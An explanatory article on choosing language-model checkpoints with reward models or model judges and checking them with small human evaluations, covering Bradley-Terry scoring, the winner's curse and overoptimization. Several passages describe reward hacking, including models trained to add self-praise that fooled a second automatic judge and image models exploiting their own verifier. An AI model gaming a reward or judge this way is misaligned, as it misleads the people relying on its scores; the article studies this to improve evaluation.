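# Checking reward-based model selection with small human evaluations

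## How a learned reward comes to choose the model, and where people come back in

Reward-based model selection means choosing which version of a language model to keep using an automatic score that stands in for human judgment. Developers who train models to give responses that people like end up with many versions, and asking people to evaluate every version is slow and expensive. They instead use a second model to score the versions and keep the one with the best score. Often they then ask people about only that version, as a spot check much smaller than the automatic evaluation. How far the spot check can be trusted depends on what the automatic score measures and how the developers chose the version that people evaluated.

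### From human choices to a score

The reward is learned from preference data. Each item consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater chose. The rater need not say how good either response is. Some studies also let raters answer "tie", which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a third label.

A reward model turns such choices into a score. Developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it produces a single number for a prompt and a response instead of more text. They then fit that number to the preference data, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

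P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.45, or 69%, that the rater chooses A. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if B.

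The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores leaves it at 69%, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The two responses in a training pair share a prompt, so all the scores for any one prompt can shift by the same arbitrary amount without changing any prediction. Average scores for two models are therefore comparable only if both models answered the same prompts.

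A higher average score also doesn't guarantee that people would choose a model more often. Suppose one model's response scores 6 points higher than another's on one prompt and 1 point lower on each of four others. Its average is 0.4 points higher, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer its responses only about 41% of the time.

A simulated annotator is a language model that stands in for a human rater. Developers give it the user's question and two responses, and prompt it to choose between them. The prompt that Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench includes instructions to disregard the order and length of the responses, though a model may not follow them, and allows three verdicts: A, B or a tie. A reward model can score a response on its own, but a simulated annotator like this needs a second response to compare it with, so developers also need a comparison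 model to generate one.

The reward model and the simulated annotator are both proxies, meaning automatic scores that stand in for human judgment. One can also be trained on the other's choices. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who fit reward models to choices made by language models, partly because human labels are expensive. When a team has done this, the spot check may be the first time a person judges anything.

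### Why training leaves so many candidates

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved states of the model that developers can evaluate and keep as the final one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and had between 10 and 31 to choose from in each run. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

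Developers also run the training more than once. When they train a model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well with a reward model, they normally add a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model drifts from the one it started as. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible responses, and β sets the price of drifting. A small β lets the score climb further, at a greater risk of overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while human preference stalls or falls. Nobody knows the right β beforehand, so teams try several. They do the same with learning rates, with random seeds and with whole training methods. For a new base model Lambert recommends about ten learning rates over a wide range, a second sweep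 in the promising region, and then several seeds of the best settings. He is frank about the reason: a run that happens to turn out well is a real gain, which the team can keep. An evaluation that happens to turn out well is not, and the two are easy to confuse.

The candidates are all the checkpoints and variants the proxy will choose among. Validation loss, the training loss measured on held-out examples, is a limited basis for this choice. In supervised fine-tuning, it measures how much probability the model gives to each piece of a reference response, but it doesn't assess the responses the model writes itself. In Chang and colleagues' runs, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave 0.76 points less accuracy than keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). On the mathematics runs, choosing by the correctness of generated answers did 0.71 points better than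 choosing by loss, but they could not show that it beat keeping the last checkpoint. They measured accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions, so their results bear on human preference only by analogy.

Loss is no better a guide to final performance in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18 between low validation loss and good final performance, pooled over model sizes. On average, the configuration with the lowest loss performed about halfway between the best and the worst, or somewhat below. One reason is that the DPO loss depends on β, so losses from runs with different values of β are not directly comparable.

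*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, found that lower validation loss went with higher judged quality when the base model, dataset and tuning method were fixed, a pattern that held in 14 of 16 combinations. This seems to conflict with the result of Chang and colleagues, who also held the recipe fixed. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and the checkpoints of a single run may be too similar for loss to distinguish them. A reasonable reading is that loss can help shortlist candidates within one recipe but is a poor guide across recipes. The question hardly arises in reinforcement learning against a reward model, because training there optimizes the proxy's own score, apart from the KL penalty.

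Someone or something must therefore judge the responses. Three values of β, four learning rates, two seeds and ten checkpoints per run make 240 candidates, and 300 comparisons for each make 72,000 judgments. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the price of crowdworkers as $300 per thousand judgments, which comes to $21,600. Its simulated annotators, at $12 per thousand, would cost $864.

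### The selection, step by step

The details vary from team to team, but the procedure usually runs as follows.

1. The team sets aside prompts that no candidate saw in training.
2. Every candidate answers every one of these prompts, under the same sampling settings.
3. The proxy scores the responses. With a reward model the result for each candidate is an average score; with a simulated annotator it is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins against a fixed comparison model.
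4. The team keeps the candidate with the highest result.
5. Raters see a small sample of the kept model's responses, each beside a comparison model's response to the same prompt, in random order and without labels, and say which they prefer.

Steps 1 to 4 are also common outside work on human preference. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every training step, scored each on a fixed held-out set with 100 examples per category, and kept the one with the highest score. The score was the training reward, a language model's judgment of correctness. Using held-out examples guards against choosing a checkpoint that has merely memorized its training examples, but not against faults in the judge, because the same judge was used for both training and selection.

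In an earlier case, *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) used a simulated annotator to choose the checkpoint. After each pass through the training data, the annotator compared the checkpoint's responses to 100 held-out prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo, with a correction for length. This method selected the checkpoint from pass 11. Validation loss would have selected the one from pass 2, which did worse.

Teams also differ in which checkpoints they keep. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which scores a checkpoint by its reward on the hardest recent training examples, allows for either saving checkpoints regularly and choosing later or keeping only the best one so far. Keeping only the best one saves disk space, but the team then has no other checkpoint to use if people dislike it.

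Teams need not choose a model by its proxy score alone. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 chose a checkpoint with stronger mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over the ones that did best on chat benchmarks with simulated annotators.

### What the raters' answers add up to

Step 5 yields a short list of choices. The table shows an invented one, with ten prompts and one rater for each.

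| Comparison | Prompt | The rater preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite a complaint letter | Kept model |
| 2 | Explain compound interest | Kept model |
| 3 | Plan a week of meals | Comparison model |
| 4 | Translate a menu | Neither (tie) |
| 5 | Summarize a news story | Kept model |
| 6 | Suggest names for a café | Comparison model |
| 7 | Repair a spreadsheet formula | Neither (tie) |
| 8 | Prepare questions for a doctor | Kept model |
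| 9 | Write a birthday toast | Comparison model |
| 10 | Compare two phone contracts | Kept model |

A tie is a comparison in which the rater prefers neither response, and any other comparison is a decisive judgment. The table has two ties and eight decisive judgments, and the kept model won five of those eight.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response to the other's, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins five of ten comparisons, loses three and ties two. Its win rate is 50% if ties count as comparisons but not as wins, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if ties are left out. All three figures are valid, but a reader who sees "62.5%" without the rule for ties cannot tell whether raters clearly preferred the model or mostly could not distinguish it from its rival.

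The preference margin, δ, is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The true win rate is the rate we would get if the same kind of rater judged the same kind of prompt indefinitely. If that rate is 55%, δ is 5 percentage points. The ten comparisons give only an estimate of δ, which is 12.5 points when ties are left out. If one rater had chosen the other way in one of the five wins, the estimate would have been zero.

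### Cheap judgments that may be biased, costly ones that are noisy

The procedure is difficult because the proxy gives many cheap judgments that may be biased, while people give a few expensive ones that are noisy. More data reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose people like two models equally well, but the proxy slightly favours the wordier one and picks it 54% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the proxy's estimate is 54%, give or take 1 point, which is precise but wrong. An estimate from 100 human judgments centres on the right answer, 50%, but its uncertainty of about 10 points either way is too large to distinguish 50% from 54%.

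Real proxies disagree with people often enough for this to matter. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs in which people had made a decisive judgment. The better one, a proprietary model, picked the human favourite in 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject. A public one did so in 57% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures alone don't show whether the mistakes favour one of the models being compared. If mistakes fall evenly on both, they only pull the measured win rate towards 50%, and a large sample can still put the better model ahead. But mistakes that favour one model's habits can put the wrong model first.

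Human judgment remains scarce even in research on the reward models that stand in for it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on each reward model's preferences and had people vote on the results. They stopped at nine reward models because the process was "exceedingly expensive".

That experiment was a full human evaluation, in which people judged every model in the comparison and their votes produced the ranking. In a spot check, the proxy has already ranked the models, and people judge only its winner against a comparison model. This can show whether the winner beats the comparison model, but not whether people would have preferred a rejected candidate, because they were never shown one.

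When a team collects more training preferences, raters may see the same task as in a spot check, but their judgments are used to retrain the reward model, which may change the model it selects. A team that trains on its spot-check judgments improves its next reward model, but can no longer cite them as independent evidence that the new reward model chooses well.

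## What published studies have done, and why

Developers have used reward models to choose between versions of a language model since at least 2022. The best-known early projects backed up the reward scores with large human evaluations, which used dozens of raters or thousands of prompts. Some research papers from 2026 use much smaller checks, sometimes for quite different purposes.

### Reward scores as a first filter

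OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models to follow users' instructions, starting from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning on responses that contractors wrote, training a reward model on contractors' rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

The team also used the reward model to choose the supervised model. They ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 passes through the data and selected the final version by its reward score on a validation set. Validation loss got worse after the first pass, but longer training raised both the reward score and human ratings. This supports using the reward score to compare checkpoints far apart in a run, though not necessarily neighbouring ones.

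The team applied the same rule to the models it compared InstructGPT with. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and in each case kept the checkpoint with the highest reward score. It also used reward scores to choose a prompt for plain GPT-3. Two authors each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make the model follow instructions better, and the team kept the text with the highest score. Applying the rule to both sides made the comparison fairer. If a team selects the best of its own checkpoints but does no such selection for a rival model, part of the measured difference may be due to the selection.

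About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test produced the training data and carried out the main evaluations. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with introductory text in 71% (±4 points). A separate group that had produced no training data ranked the models similarly. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the training contractors agreed with one another, so the reward model was a reasonable stand-in for a single judgment. But the team put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

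Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on human preferences in five rounds, named RLHF-V1 to V5, each of which produced several variants. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say they chose among these variants by first looking at scores from their latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed". They later validated the major versions with human evaluations.

They also tested the reward models. Three annotators graded answers to helpfulness and safety prompts on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reward scores were well calibrated with these grades overall. Reward scores for different prompts may not share a scale, so this agreement gives some reason to trust an average over many prompts.

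A reward model can pass such a test and still fail later, once the model being trained has learned to exploit its weaknesses. Touvron and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. As a safeguard, they also checked a second, more general reward model trained on a variety of open-source preference data. They saw no divergence between the reward and human preferences, and suggested that updating the models repeatedly may have helped. When they next collected preferences, they sampled responses from both the new model and its predecessor, so the annotators' ordinary work also compared the two versions at no extra cost.

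The team found one fault only by reading the outputs. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, although the models had been improving overall. The team had been training each version only on samples from the version before. It then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which it says solved the problem. An average reward can hide a loss like this when gains on other prompts outweigh it.

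The comparison with ChatGPT shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round. The developers acknowledged that these reward models might favour Llama 2-Chat, so they also asked GPT-4 to judge. This gave the latest version a smaller advantage, but its win rate was still above 60%. People then compared the largest version with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each. Llama 2-Chat won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Without ties, its win rate is about 53%. The automatic evaluation used different prompts, 584 for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. The developers claimed only that their model was competitive with ChatGPT, which the human result supports.

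### A simulator tested against people

Neither project directly tested whether a proxy would rank a whole set of models as people would. Dubois and colleagues tested this with AlpacaFarm, a system in which simulated annotators both supply the training preferences and evaluate the finished models. They intended researchers to develop training methods cheaply in simulation and then rerun the best one on real human preferences.

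All the methods started from LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. The researchers trained models with simulated preferences and had simulated annotators evaluate them. They then used several of the same methods to train models with human preferences and had crowdworkers evaluate those. Both evaluations measured win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions from five public test sets. The human evaluation cost $242 per model.

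Thirty-four crowdworkers took a 25-question qualification test, and the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them most. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Random answers would produce the same result, so the decision is understandable. But using a language model's choices to help select the people who check language models can make human and model judgments look more alike than they are.

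The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of single comparisons, and another crowdworker agreed with the majority on 66%. These figures measure item-level agreement, which is how often the proxy and people pick the same response. Choosing between models depends more on model-level agreement, or how well the proxy's ranking of models matches the human ranking. The table gives the win rates used to rank the models.

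| Model | How it was made | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI model | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI model | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Returns the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
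| SFT 52k | Supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | Older OpenAI model | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | Base model without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. Dubois and colleagues report two reversals. People preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k and PPO to ChatGPT, while the simulated annotators ranked each pair the other way round. The researchers did not regard either as a major mistake. The human differences were 3.6 and 2.2 points, and each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT for shorter responses, which put it at a disadvantage because both kinds of annotator favoured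 long ones. Even so, the simulated annotators put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead of PPO, while people put it slightly behind. Part of that gap may come from the training data, since the two columns show PPO models trained on different preferences.

The correlation is weaker evidence for choosing a checkpoint than it appears. It rests on ten models whose human win rates range from 6.5% to 69.8%, and almost any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. Without the four models that the researchers did not train, the correlation is 0.94, the value produced by one swap between neighbours in a list of six. Checkpoints from a single run usually have much closer win rates than these models, so they are harder to rank correctly.

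The list also leaves out two methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning. Dubois and colleagues did not pay for human evaluation of them because both had done badly with simulated annotators during development, so we cannot tell from the 0.98 correlation whether people would also have rejected them. The paper reports another correlation, with an r² of 0.97, between results on the 805 test instructions and results on 200 real user requests. Simulated annotators judged both sets, so this correlation supports the choice of instructions but not the choice of judge.

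### Choosing a method and keeping a model

AlpacaFarm worked well for choosing a training method to rerun on human preferences, but much less well for producing a model to use directly. In simulation, PPO training raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when crowdworkers judged the best PPO model trained in simulation, its win rate was 43%, against 44% for the model before PPO. PPO training on human preferences produced a model with a 55% win rate.

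Settings did not transfer reliably either. The researchers chose a KL penalty of 0.02 for training on human preferences and 0.002 for training on simulated ones. They attribute such differences to changes in the scale of the reward. So even if a simulator ranks methods correctly, tuning on it can give the wrong KL penalty for training on human data.

The researchers also tried a single GPT-4 prompt as a simpler alternative to their pool of 13 simulated annotators. It agreed with people about as often as the pool did, and it was far more consistent. Its judgments typically differed from the majority 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human judgments. That consistency hid overoptimization. With human preferences, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models optimized the reward harder, the pattern that scaling studies of overoptimization try to predict. When the single GPT-4 prompt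 supplied the preferences and judged the results, the win rate never fell. The prompt also ranked best-of-1024 far above PPO, although people preferred PPO.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that variation between human judgments makes the reward model less accurate, leaving more errors for the policy to exploit. In line with this, simulated annotators reproduced the fall in win rate when the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of their training judgments, but not when they left the judgments unchanged. A team that looked only at item-level agreement would have had no reason to reject the consistent GPT-4 annotator, and would have trained for too long because it didn't show the fall. However, a PPO model trained on that annotator's preferences reached a human win rate of 50%, compared with 43% for one trained on the noisier pool's preferences.

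When to stop PPO was an important choice because training ran for 390 steps but performance peaked after 40 to 80. The two models that the researchers trained on simulated preferences and showed to crowdworkers came from steps 40 and 30. The paper's appendix on implementation notes the early peak but gives no explicit rule for choosing the step. If the researchers used human win rates to choose it, the chosen model's result is the best of several noisy numbers and probably a little too high. The human evaluation is a more independent check if they used simulated annotators instead.

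Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind AlpacaFarm, warned in its summary of the project that the PPO results were specific to the test instructions and the annotators. It did not know how much of the gain came from style rather than correctness. This concern was reasonable, because the average response grew from 278 to 570 characters when the supervised model returned the highest-scoring of 16 responses. Crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. When people and the proxy both favour longer responses, a human evaluation won't reveal the proxy's bias toward length.

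### The same kind of judge at both ends

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) used a language model as a simulated annotator to choose the checkpoint, then measured the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and WildBench, which also use language models as judges. Testing on new prompts does not protect against a preference that the annotator and the benchmark judges share.

*Instruct-SkillMix* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on only 4,000 synthetic examples. The model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.76% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.50% for Claude 3 Opus, a much stronger model by reputation. On WildBench, where higher is better, it scored −36.91 and Claude 3 Opus scored −21.20. The two benchmarks therefore rank the models in opposite orders, but the paper presents the AlpacaEval result as evidence that its model had reached a similar level. The comparison was also less even-handed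 than OpenAI's, because the researchers reported their own best checkpoint but took the other models' results from public leaderboards.

The paper defends this approach by noting that rankings on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks broadly match human rankings. Like AlpacaFarm's 0.98, this is evidence of model-level agreement, and a ranking that is right overall can still misplace a particular model, especially one selected for high scores from a similar judge. Using a judge related to the model that wrote the training data adds a further risk, because Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour responses from their own underlying model.

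A later experiment shows that a second judge can miss serious damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models using a language model as judge and deliberately added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, which in one run was self-praise. The model from that run scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat responses, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewarded the habits it had learned. In a similar run on health questions, however, the self-praising model did worse on Arena-Hard as well. A second automatic judge is therefore worth having, but a good score from it is weaker evidence than it looks.

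### Small human checks in 2026

Three papers from 2026 show how varied small human checks have become. They are examples, and say nothing about how common the practice is.

In the first study, *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on preferences about how accurately its images showed written text. An existing method raised the text-accuracy score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered a separate score for following the prompt from 0.63 to 0.46. Their method raised both, to 0.87 and 0.65. Because automatic scores cannot establish that images are better, they also ran a human comparison on 30 prompts.

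*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines image models that learn from their own assessments of their images. Its authors wanted to know whether people could see the resulting loss of faithfulness to the prompt, and how well automatic scores tracked human judgment. Wang and colleagues used an automatic rule to identify the training step at which a model began to exploit its judge. Five of them, who did not know what the rule had found, checked whether the exploitation was visible around that step.

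| Paper | Part played by automatic scores | Human check | Question for the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Measured text accuracy, prompt-following and image quality | 30 prompts, with pairs of images from the new method and each rival | Which image has more accurate text, and which looks better? |
| *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* | Identified the median of five training runs | 100 prompts in each of three comparisons, with three raters from outside the team | Which of two images is better? |
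| Wang and colleagues | Dated the start of exploitation | Blinded audit by five authors | Is the exploitation visible around this step? |

Han and colleagues report that people generally preferred their method for visual quality and found it competitive on text accuracy. Asking about the two separately was sensible because the training preferences had rewarded only text accuracy. But with 30 prompts, each prompt accounts for more than 3 percentage points of the result.

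Researchers recruited four raters for the study of self-assessing image models and removed one based on their answers to trick questions, in which one image belonged to an unrelated prompt. The other three made about 900 judgments in total, not counting the trick questions. The researchers trained with five random seeds, fixed the checkpoint at step 2,000, and, unusually, showed raters images from the run with the median score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts. Choosing the median run gives up any gain from selecting the best one, but the human result then describes what the training method normally produces. *PragReST*, by contrast, kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward on held-out examples.

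People did not compare models in the audit by Wang and colleagues. The rule found the first step at which the biased score was far enough above the clean one and enough of the high-scoring responses used the trick. That step ranged from 68 to 478, depending on the task and the bias. Knowing it is useful to anyone who selects by reward, because a checkpoint from long after it could have an excellent reward and be worse at the task. But the audit can only confirm that the exploitation was visible, and it was not designed to show which checkpoint people would prefer.

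### Stated reasons and likely ones

The reasons teams give most plainly for letting a proxy choose are saving money and time. Touvron and colleagues mention both, and speed may matter more to a team that has to choose variants in every round. Stanford CRFM said the simulated process took 24 hours and $200, while collecting human feedback could take up to several weeks and thousands of dollars. OpenAI seems to have had a different reason for using the reward score to choose its supervised model. Right after stating the selection rule, the paper reports that validation loss was a poor guide, which suggests that the team wanted a measure that followed human ratings more closely.

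Studies mostly say they added human evaluations because they did not fully trust the reward. Touvron and colleagues worried that training would exploit the reward, and that their reward model would favour their own chatbot. They tried to address both concerns by using other automatic judges as well as people. Han and colleagues used human evaluations because a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better image.

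None of this explains why a check should be as small as 30 prompts. At AlpacaFarm's rate of about 30 cents a judgment, 30 judgments would cost $9 and 900 would cost $270, which is little compared with the cost of training most models. Image comparisons and expert raters may cost more, but the more likely obstacle is the work of writing instructions, building an interface, and finding and testing raters. AlpacaFarm offered $6.50 to each person who took its qualification test, so testing 34 people would have cost about $221, nearly as much as evaluating a model. A team that uses its own members as raters avoids most of this, though using authors as raters creates other problems.

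Reviewers' expectations probably play a part too. If a paper claims that people will prefer its model, reviewers may ask whether this was tested with people, and even a small human evaluation is enough to answer them. This is an inference, and hard to confirm, because authors have little reason to write that they ran an evaluation to satisfy reviewers. If it is right, it would help explain why some checks are just large enough to report.

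## Why the checkpoint with the highest reward may not be the one people prefer

If raters in a spot check don't prefer the model with the highest proxy score, there are two likely explanations, and they need different remedies. The model may have scored highest partly by luck because the proxy scored each candidate on a limited set of prompts (selection noise), or the proxy may reward something people don't value (proxy error). Scoring more prompts reduces selection noise but not proxy error, which further training often makes worse.

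### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a team has K equally good checkpoints and a proxy that is right on average. Each checkpoint's score is its true quality plus a random error that depends on which prompts the team used. Assume the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same standard error. Because the checkpoints are equally good, the one with the highest score has the largest error.

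With ten checkpoints, that error is usually substantial. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors too high. The chance that all ten are is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so about half the time the best score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high.

The same reasoning gives the average for any K. If Φ(z) is the chance that one error is below z standard errors, then Φ(z)^K is the chance that all K errors are. The average size of the largest error, in standard errors, is

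κ(K) = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The table converts this into percentage points for a win rate near 50% without ties. The standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 3.5 points for 200 prompts and 1.6 points for 1,000.

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | With 200 prompts | With 1,000 prompts |
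|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 240 | 2.8 | 9.9 points | 4.4 points |

If ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50% against a comparison model, the highest measured win rate on 200 prompts will average about 55% and the lowest about 45%. The team will see a wide range of scores and a winner that looks clearly better than the comparison model. If raters then find no difference, the team may blame the proxy, even though it has no systematic fault.

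This inflation is the winner's curse. Real checkpoints do differ in quality, so some of the leader's advantage is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much. On average, the genuine share of the leader's advantage over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and e is the standard error of each score, leaving out any error that all the candidates share. If s is 2 points and e is 3.5, the share is about a quarter. The best of ten would lead the average by just over 6 points, of which about 1.5 would be real. Keeping the leader is still the best choice if noise is the only problem. The mistake is to believe its score.

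Candidates normally answer the same prompts, which makes their errors correlated and the winner's curse smaller. An unusually easy set of prompts raises every candidate's score, so it doesn't help any of them come first. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 5.4 points in the example to 3.8.

Using more prompts also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many. With ten equally good candidates and independent errors, keeping it below 1 point would take about 5,900 prompts. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that weren't used to choose it takes far fewer. The chance errors that helped it get chosen don't affect the new score, so even 200 new prompts remove the bias, although the new score still has a standard error of 3.5 points.

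### Selection noise in practice

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems that repeatedly revise their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The system scored them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also tested the result on 600 questions the system never used. They selected instructions by accuracy, so their results apply to checkpoints chosen by reward only by analogy, but both methods keep whatever scores best.

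In preregistered experiments, systems that selected on 16 questions ended with scores on those questions 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The systems reused the same selection questions for up to 20 rounds, and the gap grew over the first few rounds. A team that tries new hyperparameters every week and always selects on the same prompts is in a similar position.

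Some of the reported progress was not real. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, systems with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks. Accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These averages come from only four runs per task, but four more runs also greatly overstated the gains.

Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. The fresh data made the reports more accurate but did not improve the choices. Hu and Tang also tried choosing on half of the selection questions and accepting the winner only if it beat the current version on the other half. This method ended 1.6 points below keeping the best scorer, with a standard error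 of 1.2, so it showed no benefit. Choosing on half as much data probably hurt the result.

Chang and colleagues measured how much a larger validation set improves the choice of checkpoint within a single training run. In 60 supervised fine-tuning runs on mathematics, the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers scored 0.32 points higher on new questions (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56) when they used about 310 validation examples instead of 32. In 12 runs on commonsense questions, using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 added 0.87 points.

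These improvements are real, but they mostly make up for bad choices on small validation sets. Compared with keeping the last checkpoint, selection on the full validation set gained 0.01 points in mathematics (−0.33 to 0.35) and 0.09 in commonsense reasoning (−0.06 to 0.22). Choosing a checkpoint hardly mattered in these runs, even though the observed gap between the best and worst was typically 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning against a reward model may be different, because later checkpoints can be substantially worse. A team needs the last checkpoint, or one fixed in advance, as a baseline to tell whether its selection procedure achieved anything.

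The winner's curse also affects comparisons between finished models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 public benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, where language models judge the responses. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. By this estimate, the leading score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, with an excess of more than 1 point on seven benchmarks.

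On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. That is small for a field of 173 models, presumably because they all attempted the same tasks and most were too far behind to win by luck. But it is larger than the median improvement each time the top score rose in 2025, which was 0.8 points. The researchers separately ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the rest, and found that their correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A team with no spare prompts could use a similar correction if it saves every candidate's result on every prompt.

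Another option is to keep some prompts out of the search. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix a shortlist of candidates and use a separate pool of test items. They split the pool many times, each time using one part to choose among the candidates and the other to evaluate the choice, and average the results. The average measures how well the selection procedure works, which may differ from how good the chosen model is. In their main experiments, the procedure weights the candidates instead of picking one. A candidate that scores 55% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 50%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. A team that wants to know how good its chosen checkpoint is should score it on fresh prompts.

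### Why human preference peaks before the reward

A response's proxy score equals its true quality plus the proxy's error. Training against the proxy raises this sum, whether the increase comes from quality or error. Early in training, much of the gain usually comes from better responses, but later more of it comes from the proxy's errors.

Human preference peaks first because the error in the proxy score is often still growing when true quality stops rising. The proxy score then keeps rising and peaks later, if at all. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward will then choose one that comes after the one people liked best.

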